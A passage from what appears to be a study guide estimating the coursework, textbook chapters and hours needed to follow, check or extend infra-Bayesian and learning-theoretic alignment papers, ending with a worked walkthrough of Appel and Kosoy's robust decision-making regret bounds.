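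Bob would have stopped betting after a few losses if his hypotheses had included "Omega picks the question I'll miss", so the example is less damaging to Bayesians than it looks. Gelb's deeper claim, which Kosoy shares, is that no agent can fully model an opponent more complex than itself. One commenter on the post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a rule it can't compute. For instance, it can tell "size of the largest clique" from "size of the largest independent set" by asking about a graph in which every pair of points is connected, where the first is the number of points and the second is 1. Another commenter granted this but called such cases contrived, since nobody could write down a learnable class that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right about the universe as a whole, but it leaves open how often realizability fails badly enough to matter in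 narrower tasks.

Credal sets are enough for the robust-bandit papers but not for an agent that updates its beliefs, and the 2020 introduction has the best short explanation of why. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets a reward of 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, and if the coin shows heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" has the best guarantee, an average reward of at least 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25.

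Now suppose the coin shows heads. Either answer could earn nothing, so an agent that discards the tails branch sees no difference between them and may abandon its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember that the tails branch was worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The constant in an a-measure stores these numbers.

| Part of Gelb's sequence | Content | Which papers it serves | When to read it |
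|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case against realizability | *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* | Before the papers |
| 2 | Policies, traps, learnability | Kosoy's papers on agents that act in the world | Before the papers |
| 3 | Credal sets, worst-case decisions, regret | The robust-bandit papers | Before the papers |
| 4 | MDPs whose transitions are credal sets | Appel and Kosoy's reinforcement-learning results | With the paper |
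| 5 | Beyond credal sets, Newcomb's problem and its relatives | Ahamed and colleagues | With the paper |

All five parts are for readers who want to follow the results. Gelb puts most of the longer proofs in separate posts for those who want to check them. The fourth part is also relevant to hidden states, because it shows how an agent can merge states, stay agnostic about the details it has lost and still have a performance guarantee.

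The terminology varies between texts. Gelb minimises the largest expected loss, while Kosoy and Pathak maximise the smallest expected reward, which is the same rule with the sign changed. The hypotheses Gelb calls "causal laws" are called "belief functions" in the 2020 posts, where "Murphy" is the adversary who picks the worst case.

Kosoy's recorded lectures for the winter 2024 cohort of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, cover the wider agenda. They work better as a second pass than as an introduction. She apologises for the sound quality, and written definitions are easier to go back to. The lectures leave out metacognitive agents and infra-Bayesian physicalism, two later branches of her work.

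Some results still appear only in the original posts, so researchers who want to extend the theory will eventually need those posts. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) contains problems for people who want to develop their own proofs in the theory. Working through these problems is a better introduction to the 2020 material than reading it straight through.

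## Courses, self-study and how long the preparation takes

Someone who knows undergraduate probability and linear algebra can read the chapters needed to follow the alignment papers in about 80 hours, or about 160 with exercises. Checking the proofs takes about 250 hours, and extending the results at least 325. These are rough estimates, and a reader who manages two pages an hour instead of three will need about 50% more time. Courses can replace some of the reading, but most offer little to anyone who isn't enrolled.

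### The courses

The course closest to the needs of alignment readers ran online for six weeks in March and April 2025. In *Announcement learning theory online course*, its organisers, Gergely Szucs and Kōshin, planned an hour of lectures, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems each week, or about 24 hours in all. They wanted participants as skilled in mathematics as a maths major, with or without the degree, who hoped to answer hard questions about PAC learning, VC dimension, bandits and MDPs. Szucs, who has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked with Kosoy for two years, was to give the lectures.

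In October 2025, Kosoy published what appear to be the course recordings in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers*, together with lecture notes, homework and recorded discussions of the homework. The organisers had no plans to repeat the course, which covers only the first part of the preparation for infra-Bayesianism. Szucs had written a long set of problems for an AI safety workshop in 2024, and the organisers realised that teaching people to solve them would take a very long course, so they tried a six-week course first.

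Two of Rakhlin's courses follow the material in Foster and Rakhlin's monograph. MIT's *Statistical Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making* (2023) had 27 lectures in 90-minute slots: three on statistical and online learning, ten on various kinds of bandits, three on introductory reinforcement learning, four on general decision making and seven on larger reinforcement-learning problems. The course page lists no recordings or homework, so people outside the course can use it only for the order and pace of topics. For example, UCB, UCB-VI and the proof of the general lower bound each take a full lecture.

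The shorter course, *On the Foundations of Interactive Decision-Making* (Rakhlin, 2025), consisted of four three-hour sessions at CREST, a French research centre. Its nine topics include some that the monograph omits or treats briefly, such as adversarial environments and decisions where the learner can't see its reward, as in the spam-filter example. Because twelve hours is very little time for these topics and the syllabus lists only the monograph as a reference, the course is mainly useful as a list of what to look up after finishing the monograph.

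The University of Washington taught CSE 542 in spring 2026 from Agarwal and colleagues' monograph. The course page lists a fifth author, Brantley, so there is evidently a later version than the January 2022 draft. Its chapter numbers may differ, so it is safer to match chapters by title. The grade comes from three homework sets, worth 20% each, and a project worth 40%, a primer on a research area for someone about to enter it. Before starting, students should know the main concentration inequalities, including the version for data that depends on earlier choices. The instructor strongly recommends some background in bandits and online learning, and points students without it to *Bandit Algorithms*. The page also has an ungraded self-test, and a prepared student should be able to answer most of the questions mentally.

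Yale's S&DS 685, *Reinforcement Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, ran in 2023 and 2025 and has interactive notes in 11 chapters. The first five cover MDPs, planning and learning from samples. Only the sixth is about exploration, and the rest cover deep reinforcement learning, the Go program AlphaGo and the training of language models on human feedback. The notes suit someone who wants to see how MDP theory connects to current AI systems, but they have only one chapter on regret bounds, while *Bandit Algorithms* has dozens.

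CMPUT 656 at the University of Alberta teaches bandits from Lattimore and Szepesvári's book, and one of the book's authors is the instructor. Students complete assignments, a take-home midterm and a take-home final.

A Columbia graduate course uses three of the four texts in one semester. Its readings include chapters 4 and 5 and Appendix B of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David; chapters 4, 7, 11 and 19 of Lattimore and Szepesvári; and about half of Agarwal and colleagues' monograph. The bandit chapters are nearly the ones readers need to follow the robust-bandit papers. Students had a month for each of two problem sets, and the solutions to both are online. The course leaves out the Littlestone dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient, so it doesn't prepare students for *Ambiguous Online Learning* or Appel and Kosoy's paper.

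| Course | Text | Main content | Recordings | Homework | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szucs's lectures, published by Kosoy | Own notes | Statistical learning theory | Yes | Yes, with recorded discussions | Spring 2025 |
| MIT 9.522 | Notes that became Foster and Rakhlin | Online learning, bandits, DEC, reinforcement learning | None listed | None listed | Autumn 2023 |
| CREST | Foster and Rakhlin | The same, in 12 hours | None listed | None listed | March 2025 |
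| Washington CSE 542 | Agarwal and colleagues | Reinforcement-learning theory | None listed | Three sets and a project | Spring 2026 |
| Yale S&DS 685 | Own notes | MDPs to language-model training | None listed | None listed | 2023 and 2025 |
| Alberta CMPUT 656 | Lattimore and Szepesvári | Bandits, a little on MDPs | None listed | Assignments and two exams | Undated |
| Columbia | Three of the four texts | Bandits to imitation learning | None listed | Two sets with solutions, and a project | Undated |

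Readers who need only the learning theory can instead use Sutherland (2025), *Statistical Learning Theory*, a recent University of British Columbia course with self-contained notes and two 90-minute lectures a week. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book is also a standard university reference; MIT, for example, lists it first among the primary references for another of its courses, 9.520.

### When a course beats a book

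Szucs and Kōshin centred their course on problem sets because, in their experience, solving problems is what enables people to use the material. Participants paid $200 and got back $25 for each week they attended, plus the last $50 for finishing. *Bandit Algorithms* has more problems than any of these courses, but a book can't give readers a reason to keep going after the first few weeks or show them where their own proofs go wrong.

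A course is better than a book mainly for people who haven't written many proofs. A printed solution shows one correct argument, and a beginner whose own argument looks different often needs a grader to tell whether it is also valid. A course like Washington's or Alberta's is worth taking for anyone who can enrol and intends to check or extend papers.

Readers who aren't enrolled lose most of the advantage. Of the seven courses in the table, only Szucs's has public recordings. Its recorded homework discussions are probably the best substitute for a grader, because viewers can see which mistakes other learners make. A sensible approach is to try each problem before watching its discussion. Kosoy recommends Szucs's recordings to people who want to do research on the agenda and need to catch up on the background, and suggests her own MATS recordings, *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic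 agenda*, as a complement.

A book is usually faster than a course for someone who has already taken a few proof-based courses. They can skip the proofs they know, and the sections needed to follow a paper leave out most of what a semester course covers. The Columbia course, for instance, spends two weeks on policy gradients, which a reader doesn't need for any of the regret-bound papers.

At the University of Arizona in autumn 2024, every student in a reinforcement-learning theory class had to present one paper for an hour and go over the materials with the instructor beforehand, according to *Presentation information*. The suggested papers include Jaksch and colleagues' work on learning without resets. Two or three people can easily do the same with any alignment paper, and explaining it at a whiteboard for an hour quickly exposes any step the speaker has only skimmed.

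### From pages to hours

Lattimore and Szepesvári expect readers to finish most chapters of their book in an afternoon. It has 483 pages in 38 chapters, an average of 12.7 pages per chapter. If an afternoon is four hours, they would read slightly more than three pages an hour.

This leaves out most of the exercises. In Szucs and Kōshin's plan, problem sets take up two of the four weekly hours, so one hour of exercises for each hour of reading is a reasonable starting point. For the six chapters of *Bandit Algorithms* that readers need first, that is 26 hours. At about nine exercises per chapter, the six chapters contain about 55, so a reader who spends an hour on each would do about half of them.

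The US federal definition of a credit hour provides an independent check. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) defines it as at least one hour of class and two hours of other work a week for about fifteen weeks, and a later wording keeps the same figures. One credit therefore takes at least about 45 hours, and a three-credit course at least about 135.

The MIT course had 27 lectures of 1.5 hours each, or 40.5 hours in class. Adding the federal minimum of two hours of other work for each hour in class brings the total to 121.5 hours. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, which grew out of the course, has about 205 pages. Reading it at three pages an hour and spending as long again on exercises takes about 137 hours. The two figures are close, although Foster and Rakhlin have rewritten the text since 2023 and the course total assumes only the minimum work outside class.

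Lattimore and Szepesvári also say that one lecture is enough to present most chapters. Six chapters would then take 6 × 1.5 = 9 hours of class and 18 hours outside it. That total of 27 hours is about half the 52 that reading and exercises would take at the pace above, but someone studying alone has to work out what matters in each chapter without a lecturer to pick it out.

### Chapter by chapter

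The next table gives reading times for the chapters selected in earlier sections, at three pages an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's chapters are about as long as those in *Bandit Algorithms*, so the table counts each as an afternoon and parts of chapters as less. The hours for parts of Foster and Rakhlin's sections are based on an assumed length of about 24 pages for a full section. Gelb's online sequence on infra-Bayesianism has no page numbers, so the table lists an afternoon for each part.

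| Reading | Pages | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| **To follow the results** | | |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, chapters 2 and 3 | | 8 |
| The same, §§6.1–6.4 and §21.1 | | 4 |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapters 4 and 5 | 28 | 9 |
| The same, chapter 6 | 9 | 3 |
| The same, chapter 7 | 13 | 4 |
| The same, chapter 11 | 15 | 5 |
| The same, chapter 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, chapter 1 | 16 | 5 |
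| The same, chapter 2 | 10 | 3 |
| The same, chapter 7 | 12 | 4 |
| Foster and Rakhlin, 4.5–4.7 | | 4 |
| The same, 5.3–5.4 | | 4 |
| The same, 7.1–7.5 and the main theorem of 8.4 | | 9 |
| Gelb, parts 1–3 | | 12 |
| *Total* | | *79* |
| **Also, to check the proofs** | | |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, chapter 4, §21.2 and Appendix B | | 9 |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapters 20 and 26 | 23 | 8 |
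| Agarwal and colleagues, chapters 8 and 9 | 28 | 9 |
| Foster and Rakhlin, proofs in 8.1–8.4 | | 7 |
| Writing out six proofs without the book | | 24 |
| *Added* | | *57* |
| **Also, to extend the results** | | |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, chapter 5, §6.5 and parts of chapter 7 | | 7 |
| Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapters 13–15 | 22 | 7 |
| The same, chapter 24 and §§37.1–37.3 | 16 | 6 |
| The same, chapter 38 | 32 | 11 |
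| Gelb, parts 4 and 5 | | 8 |
| *Added* | | *39* |

The six proofs are the regret bounds for UCB, Exp3, LinUCB, UCB-VI and inverse gap weighting, and Foster and Rakhlin's main lower bound. The table allows four hours for each. Reading a proof and agreeing with it is a poor test of whether one could find a mistake in it, so this row is the last one to cut if time is short.

The estimated reading hours for *Bandit Algorithms* are somewhat generous. About 30 of the 79 pages in the first group of chapters are exercises, so readers who skip them will finish sooner. The estimate for the draft by Agarwal and colleagues may be too low, because the draft has errors and missing steps.

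The total for following covers every kind of paper, and few people need all of it. Readers who only want one paper can do much less:

- *Ambiguous Online Learning* requires only the Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David rows, or 12 hours of reading.
- Kosoy and Pathak's main text requires chapters 4 to 7 and 19 of *Bandit Algorithms* (21 hours), the third part of Gelb's sequence (4 hours) and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's sections on computing time (about 2 hours). That makes 27.
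- Skalse's papers on reward learning require chapters 1 and 15 of Agarwal and colleagues, about 9 hours.

Doing the exercises doubles each of these figures. Appel and Kosoy's paper takes the most preparation, since it is the only one that requires the 17 hours of Foster and Rakhlin, and it also relies on most of the other rows. Readers who skip it can follow the remaining papers after 62 hours.

### Three budgets

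Exercises add an hour for each hour of reading but none for the 24 hours spent writing out proofs, since that is already practice. For checking, reading takes 79 + 57 − 24 = 112 hours, so the total with exercises is 112 × 2 + 24 = 248 hours. For extending, reading takes 112 + 39 = 151 hours, so the total is 151 × 2 + 24 = 326 hours.

A reader without undergraduate probability and linear algebra has to learn them first, and the credit-hour rule gives 135 hours for each as a three-credit course. To follow a paper, about half of each course is probably enough, which adds 135 hours. The reader needs averages, variance, independence and conditional probability from the probability course, and vectors, matrices and determinants from linear algebra. Checking proofs requires both courses in full, or 270 hours. Extending results also requires a first course in analysis, with plenty of practice in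 writing proofs, for a total of 405 hours. Learning these subjects takes exercises, so even the rows below without exercises include these hours in full.

| Goal | Starting point | Exercises in the four texts | Hours | Weeks at 5 h | Weeks at 15 h | Weeks at 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Prepared | No | 79 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Following | Prepared | Yes | 158 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| Following | Unprepared | No | 214 | 43 | 14 | 5 |
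| Following | Unprepared | Yes | 293 | 59 | 20 | 7 |
| Checking | Prepared | No | 136 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Checking | Prepared | Yes | 248 | 50 | 17 | 6 |
| Checking | Unprepared | No | 406 | 81 | 27 | 10 |
| Checking | Unprepared | Yes | 518 | 104 | 35 | 13 |
| Extending | Prepared | No | 175 | 35 | 12 | 4 |
| Extending | Prepared | Yes | 326 | 65 | 22 | 8 |
| Extending | Unprepared | No | 580 | 116 | 39 | 15 |
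| Extending | Unprepared | Yes | 731 | 146 | 49 | 18 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic, because most people can't absorb eight hours of proofs a day. Someone who studies full time will probably do better by also doing something less demanding, such as simulating the algorithms. The 5-hour column doesn't include time for relearning. Chapter 7 of Agarwal and colleagues relies on ideas from chapter 7 of *Bandit Algorithms*, and someone studying five hours a week will have forgotten some of them after two months.

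The rows without exercises give reasonable time estimates for readers who want to follow the research. For readers who want to check it, they are minimums that few will match, and they are nearly meaningless for those who want to extend it.

### What could make these estimates wrong

Reading speed matters most for a prepared reader, because slower reading also means more time on exercises. At two pages an hour, checking takes 112 × 1.5 × 2 + 24 = 360 hours instead of 248. At four pages an hour, it takes 192. Chapter 6 of *Bandit Algorithms* is a good test of reading speed before starting, and the table allows three hours for it. Someone who needs six can expect the rest of the reading to take twice as long as the table allows.

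The ratio of exercise time to reading time matters nearly as much. If exercises take twice as long as the reading, the estimate comes to 360 hours. Some readers will find that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's exercises take a long time for their length. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on the book around 2019 and 2020, complained that many of the exercises either finish the proof of a lemma or introduce a new topic, and do little to help the reader remember the chapter's ideas.

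For an unprepared reader, the prerequisites matter more than the choice between a course and self-study. They take up more than half of the time needed to prepare for checking and extending results, even when exercises are included. Readers can save time by finding out early which prerequisites they already know.

Published accounts of self-study give some idea of the pace but don't report hours. Harth wrote roughly one post a week and covered Part I of the book in the first three posts. At the estimated four-hour afternoon per chapter, the seven chapters in Part I would take 28 hours, or a little over nine hours a week, not counting the writing. He found Part I harder than the two parts after it, and the book's advanced theory too difficult to cover at that speed.

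Another reader of the same Machine Intelligence Research Institute research guide reported in 2018 that he had finished six textbooks in four months and a week, or about one every three weeks, a pace one commenter called insanely fast. He could barely attempt a proof when he started, and by the end he was proving convergence results. If he studied 20 hours a week, which is a guess, his total was about 370 hours, within the 270 to 405 hours allowed here for prerequisites. Both accounts probably make self-study look quicker than it is, because people who give up after two chapters rarely write about it.

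### The requirements of Kosoy's mentorship programmes

The budget for extending stops short of research, for which Kosoy expects more preparation. For her track in an earlier round of MATS, MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis as required background. Statistical learning theory appears only among the bonus fields, and bandits don't appear. Someone who already knows probability would need the equivalent of three more courses, or 405 hours by the credit-hour rule, which is more than the budget for extending. The track also requires experience of proving difficult original theorems and of making vague ideas rigorous, which no reading budget covers.

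Kosoy clearly expects good mathematicians to pick up the learning theory along the way. Her 2025 proposal, *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, described a three-month programme with weekly calls, in which two to four participants would learn from the reading list and video lectures while working on a project. She cancelled it for lack of funding. The MATS track offered one group call a week, answers to written questions within a day or two and detailed comments on drafts, which leaves a mentor too little time to teach UCB as well.

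These programmes are short compared with the preparation. A MATS round lasts 12 weeks, or 480 hours at 40 hours a week, and the time set aside for extending would take up two-thirds of it. Kosoy now directs people who feel ready for research to her track at PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for researchers from other fields who want to work on AI safety. The current round is full-time in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*. An applicant who can already check proofs could start on a project in the first month instead of the third.

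### AI tutors

AI models can handle this material, since they drafted the appendices of Kosoy and Pathak's paper. Readers could use them to fill in steps that textbooks skip, such as the inequality in the UCB-VI proof that Agarwal and colleagues leave to a lecture. If readers spend a large share of the hours above stuck, a good AI tutor could save many of those hours.

The time that AI help saves is hard to estimate, and some of it would be lost practice. A reader who asks for the solution as soon as a proof gets difficult will finish sooner but won't practise finding the steps, which is the point of the exercises. The budgets therefore don't subtract any time for AI help.

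Students in the University of Washington's CSE 542 may use language models on their homework if they attach a link to the full transcript, on the theory that people who are comfortable sharing it have probably learned something. They may not paste in parts of the assignment or receive a substantial derivation. A reader working alone can adopt the same limit by writing out an attempt first and then asking the model only to find the first wrong step, which also provides some of the feedback a grader would give. For the six proofs in the budget for checking, the reader should not use the model until the proof is on paper.

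## Testing the preparation on one paper

Appel and Kosoy's paper on robust decision making is the best test of the preparation because it is the most demanding on the list. It combines the credal sets of the robust-bandit papers with the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), and its two applications rely on linear bandits and Markov decision processes. The table follows the order of the paper's main text.

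| Step | Section of the paper | What prepares a reader for it |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol | 1.1 | Foster and Rakhlin, 7.1 |
| Regret against the maximin value | 1.1 | Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapter 4, then part 3 of Gelb's sequence |
| Asymmetric distance | 2 | Foster and Rakhlin, 7.2, for the Hellinger distance only |
| Fuzzy DEC | 2 | Foster and Rakhlin, 7.3 and 7.5 |
| Upper bound | 2.1 and 3 | Foster and Rakhlin, 7.4, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, §21.2 |
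| Lower bound | 2.2 | Foster and Rakhlin, 8.1–8.4 |
| Robust linear bandits | 4.1 | Lattimore and Szepesvári, chapter 19, and Agarwal and colleagues, chapter 8, for covering numbers |
| Robust MDPs | 4.2 | Agarwal and colleagues, chapter 7, and part 4 of Gelb's sequence |

### The protocol and the definition of regret

In their paper on the constrained DEC, Foster, Golowich and Han assume that one fixed but unknown model generates everything the learner observes.

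Appel and Kosoy use robust models instead, so nature may choose a different distribution from an action's credal set in each round. An environment is *consistent* with a model if its distributions always lie in the model's sets. Several models can be true at once. For example, an arm that always averages 0.9 satisfies both "between 0.4 and 0.9" and "at least 0.85". The letter π stands for the whole learning algorithm in this paper, but for a single decision in Foster and Rakhlin.

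The regret of an algorithm π against a model M over T rounds is

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of ( T · maxₐ f_M(a) − E[r₁ + … + r_T] ),

where θ is an environment and f_M(a) is the guaranteed average reward of action a, which Kosoy and Pathak write as v(x).

Suppose M puts the first arm's average reward between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second arm's between 0.5 and 0.6. The guaranteed averages are 0.4 and 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5 and the benchmark for 100 rounds is 50. A learner that always pulls the first arm earns 40 if the environment always gives 0.4, so its regret is 10. If the environment always gives 0.9, the learner earns 90 and its regret is −40.

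Negative regret means that the learner earned more than the best guarantee. This can happen whenever the environment is not the worst case, so it is weak evidence of the learner's skill. The definition takes the maximum over environments, so it ignores the −40, and the regret of "always pull the first arm" against M is 10, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Within a single environment, however, good rounds offset bad ones. If the first arm gives 0.9 for 20 rounds and 0.4 for 80, the learner earns exactly 50 and has no regret, despite spending 80 rounds below the guarantee.

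If the first arm always gives 0.9 and the second 0.5, a learner that always pulls the second arm has zero regret against M. If we add a narrower model to the hypothesis class, with the first arm between 0.85 and 0.95 and the second as before, the environment is consistent with that model too. The benchmark under the narrower model is 85, so the same play has a regret of 35. Appel and Kosoy point out that an algorithm with low regret against every model in the class must earn about as much as the most optimistic true model guarantees. How well a learner exploits a favorable environment therefore depends on how many narrow models the class contains.

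### Asymmetric distance and the fuzzy DEC

The standard constrained DEC measures how much regret a learner must accept under models that its decisions would barely distinguish from its current estimate. Appel and Kosoy change it in three ways.

When beliefs are sets, whether two of them are "barely distinguishable" depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the learner believes that an arm averages between 0.5 and 0.6. A model that allows 0.4 to 0.9 includes every average the learner considers possible, so no data that fit the belief could refute the model. If the belief were 0.4 to 0.9 and the model 0.5 to 0.6, an average of 0.9 would fit the belief and refute the model. The asymmetric distance from one set to another is the largest distance from any point in the first set to the nearest point in the second. In the example, the distance from the narrow set to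 the wide one is 0. From the wide set to the narrow one, the farthest point is 0.9 and the nearest point to it is 0.6, which gives a squared Hellinger distance of 0.065. A reader who gets 0.130 has used Foster and Rakhlin's formula, which lacks a factor of ½.

Appel and Kosoy also change the regret term, so that it subtracts the learner's current estimate of the chosen action's reward. The standard term subtracts the reward that action would earn under model M. For a robust model, this is M's worst case, which may be far from what the learner gets. With the two arms above and an estimate of 0.7 for the first one, the new term for pulling it is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, where the standard term would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

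The constrained DEC ignores any model beyond the cutoff ε². The last change, which gives the *fuzzy* DEC its name, lets the adversary spread a total weight of at most 1 over the models, as long as the weighted squared distance stays within ε². A model at twice the cutoff can get a weight of one half, so a regret of 0.3 against it counts as 0.15. At ten times the cutoff, it counts as 0.03. Appel and Kosoy needed this change because the algorithm behind the best standard upper bound had no regret guarantee for models beyond the cutoff.

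In symbols, with M̄ for the current estimate, the fuzzy DEC is

dec(ε) = min over p, max over μ, of E[ max f_M − f_M̄(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε²,

where the learner draws the action a from p, and μ contains the adversary's weights.

Appel and Kosoy prove that the fuzzy DEC can be written in terms of the offset DEC, although its name suggests a slightly softened constrained DEC. It equals the minimum over γ of max(offset DEC, 0) + γε². For the problem with 100 million arms and one revealing action, it therefore gives a regret bound of order T^(3/4), which is weaker than the √T bound from the constrained DEC.

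### The upper bound

For any algorithm that estimates the model, Appel and Kosoy bound the regret of their version of Estimation-to-Decisions by

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to the true model, α limits how overoptimistic the estimates are, and each limit may fail with probability δ.

The term α has no counterpart in the standard theory, where an accurate estimate can't overestimate the reward by much. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an arm whose reward is at least 0.7 according to the true model. The environment always gives 0.8, and the estimate keeps predicting 0.9. The estimate counts as perfectly accurate because the model allows 0.9, yet it is 0.1 too high in every round.

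The estimator solves this by imitating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if that hypothesis is true and the estimate strays from it. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits whenever the estimate predicts more reward than arrives. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept winning would eventually hold more than that total, which is impossible, so the estimate can't stray from the true hypothesis or overestimate the reward for long. The closest textbook algorithm is Weighted-Majority, which uses weights where this one uses wealth.

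With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, β is ln(2,000,000) ≈ 14.5 and ε is about 0.038. The limit on α is about 538, and 2Tδ adds 20, so the bound is at least 558 before adding any loss from exploration.

### The weaker lower bound

In the standard theory, the upper and lower bounds differ only in the estimation error. Appel and Kosoy's bounds are further apart. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and estimation error.

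| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For 10,000 rounds, the second row gives an upper bound of 1,000 and a lower bound of 100. The first row matters most because it covers both applications. For linear robust bandits, the √T lower bound for ordinary linear bandits supplies the missing lower bound.

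The gap comes from a step in the proof that compares the algorithm's behavior under the estimate with its behavior under a hypothesis that imitates the estimate as closely as possible. The chance of telling the two apart over the whole game has to be smaller than the DEC, which shrinks as T grows. With a cutoff of about 1/√T, that chance might stay constant. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a smaller cutoff, which makes the DEC smaller, and therefore the bound too.

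The paper still gives a clean result about learnability. If the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, regret of order T^p with p below 1 is possible. If the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such regret.

### The two applications

Both regret bounds in the applications come from substituting the fuzzy DEC and β into the upper bound. For robust linear bandits, the fuzzy DEC is about √(WZ) · ε, where Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space and W is the number of linear conditions, and β is about Z. Setting ε = √(Z/T) gives a bound of about T · √(WZ) · √(Z/T) = Z√(WT). Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² in place of Z, so with 20 dimensions the new one is 20 times smaller. The old and new bounds also contain the same two parameters for the geometry of the problem, which cancel in the comparison.

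For robust MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, a modified fuzzy DEC is about √(HSA) · ε and β is about HS², which gives a regret bound of about √(HSA · HS² · T) = H√(S³AT). The class of all robust MDPs is too large to estimate directly. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each one with a simpler surrogate that makes predictions about only one recommended action in each state, and show that low regret against the surrogate is enough for low regret against the original.

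They compare this with H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which Tian, Wang and colleagues had proved in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020). Setting the two formulas equal and taking the sixth power shows that they cross at S⁷A/H⁶ episodes. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 5.12 billion divided by a million, or 5,120 episodes.

That number is correct but nearly useless. At 5,120 episodes both formulas give 128,000, but the learner can't lose more than 5,120 if an episode is worth at most 1, or 51,200 if each of its ten steps can give a reward of 1. Neither bound therefore guarantees anything at that point. The older formula also applies only from H³SA = 80,000 episodes, below which its theorem gives a bound of a different form.

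The two formulas also use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 in every step, while Appel and Kosoy in effect cap the value of a whole episode at 1, which they say accounts for one factor of H in the older bound. On a common scale the older bound is H(SAT²)^(1/3), and the new one is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which here is 5.12 billion episodes. The older bound becomes informative after 80,000 episodes and the new one after 3.2 million. Where the two bounds cross, both guarantee an average loss of at most 0.025 per episode. The same correction moves the crossing in the ten-room corridor from 40 episodes to 40 million. The new bound is a theoretical advance because it grows more slowly, but for a problem of this size the older one is better for any realistic number of episodes. Tian and colleagues' algorithm is also efficient, while Appel and Kosoy's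 isn't.

### Pass tests

A reader ready to follow the paper should be able to work through this example without notes. One arm has an average reward between 0.2 and 0.8, another has an average between 0.3 and 0.5, and the first is played for 200 rounds. The benchmark is 60, the regret ranges from −100 to 20 depending on the environment, and REG is 20.

Foster and Rakhlin's worked examples 7.5 and 7.6 make good exercises if the reader covers the solutions. In example 7.5, a single pull of the best arm identifies it. The solution is to spread the pulls evenly and balance a regret of about ¼ per round against information of 2/A, where A is the number of arms. With 100 arms, the bound on the DEC reaches zero at γ ≈ 12.4. In example 7.6, the learner sees every arm's reward whichever arm it pulls. The solution is to pull the apparently best arm every time, and the reader should be able to explain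 why the bound, 1/γ up to a constant, doesn't depend on the number of arms.

Two exercises in Lattimore and Szepesvári test the tools. Exercise 7.1, on choosing when to stop sampling, requires showing that the fluctuations of an average eventually outgrow any confidence width with a fixed δ. Exercise 19.3, on the number of rounds with a wide ellipsoid, requires the determinant argument from the LinUCB proof and the fact that each such round at least doubles the determinant. Readers can see how loose the resulting bound is in the two-feature case, where it gives seven rounds but the width can reach 1 at most twice, on the first pull in each of two perpendicular directions.

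Readers can test their preparation on the paper by explaining the 2 in 2T · dec(ε). Let Lₜ be the expected squared distance between the estimate and the true model in round t. The true model gets a weight of 1 if Lₜ is at most ε², and ε²/Lₜ otherwise. The weighted regret in that round is then at most dec(ε), so the actual regret is at most (1 + Lₜ/ε²) · dec(ε). Over T rounds, the factors 1 + Lₜ/ε² sum to at most T + β/ε², which equals 2T because ε² = β/T. Readers should also notice that the covering-number dimension in section 3.2 only makes sense as a ratio of two logarithms, since it would be infinite for linear bandits if the numerator were the covering number itself.

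**Extending.** Exercises 7.4 and 7.5 of Lattimore and Szepesvári cover learners that only occasionally update their choice. Solving them requires bounding how many times the learner pulls a bad arm between two decisions. For the paper, the exercise is to derive the second and third rows of the table of exponents from the statement of the lower bound, then explain why the first row is empty.

A harder question is what breaks if the learner never sees its reward, as in the spam-filter example. A good answer is that the pessimist's bets can't be settled, because the estimator computes the reward from the action and the observation. The limit on α then fails, but the limit on β still holds because the other bettors bet only on observations. A reader who works this out without help is ready to look for a replacement.

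### How preparation fails

Some readers can recite a theorem but have never put numbers into it. They know that Appel and Kosoy's bound "improves on" the earlier one and would repeat the figure of 5,120 episodes without noticing that both bounds exceed the largest possible loss. Readers can catch this by evaluating every bound at one concrete size and comparing it with that loss.

Readers who move between papers tend to use the wrong benchmark. Kosoy and Pathak warn that related frameworks define regret differently, in ways that can be subtle. Suppose a learner scores 1 each time its choice of heads or tails matches an opponent's. If the learner always plays heads and the opponent always plays tails, the learner has scored 0 after 100 rounds.

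| Benchmark | Used by | Benchmark total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
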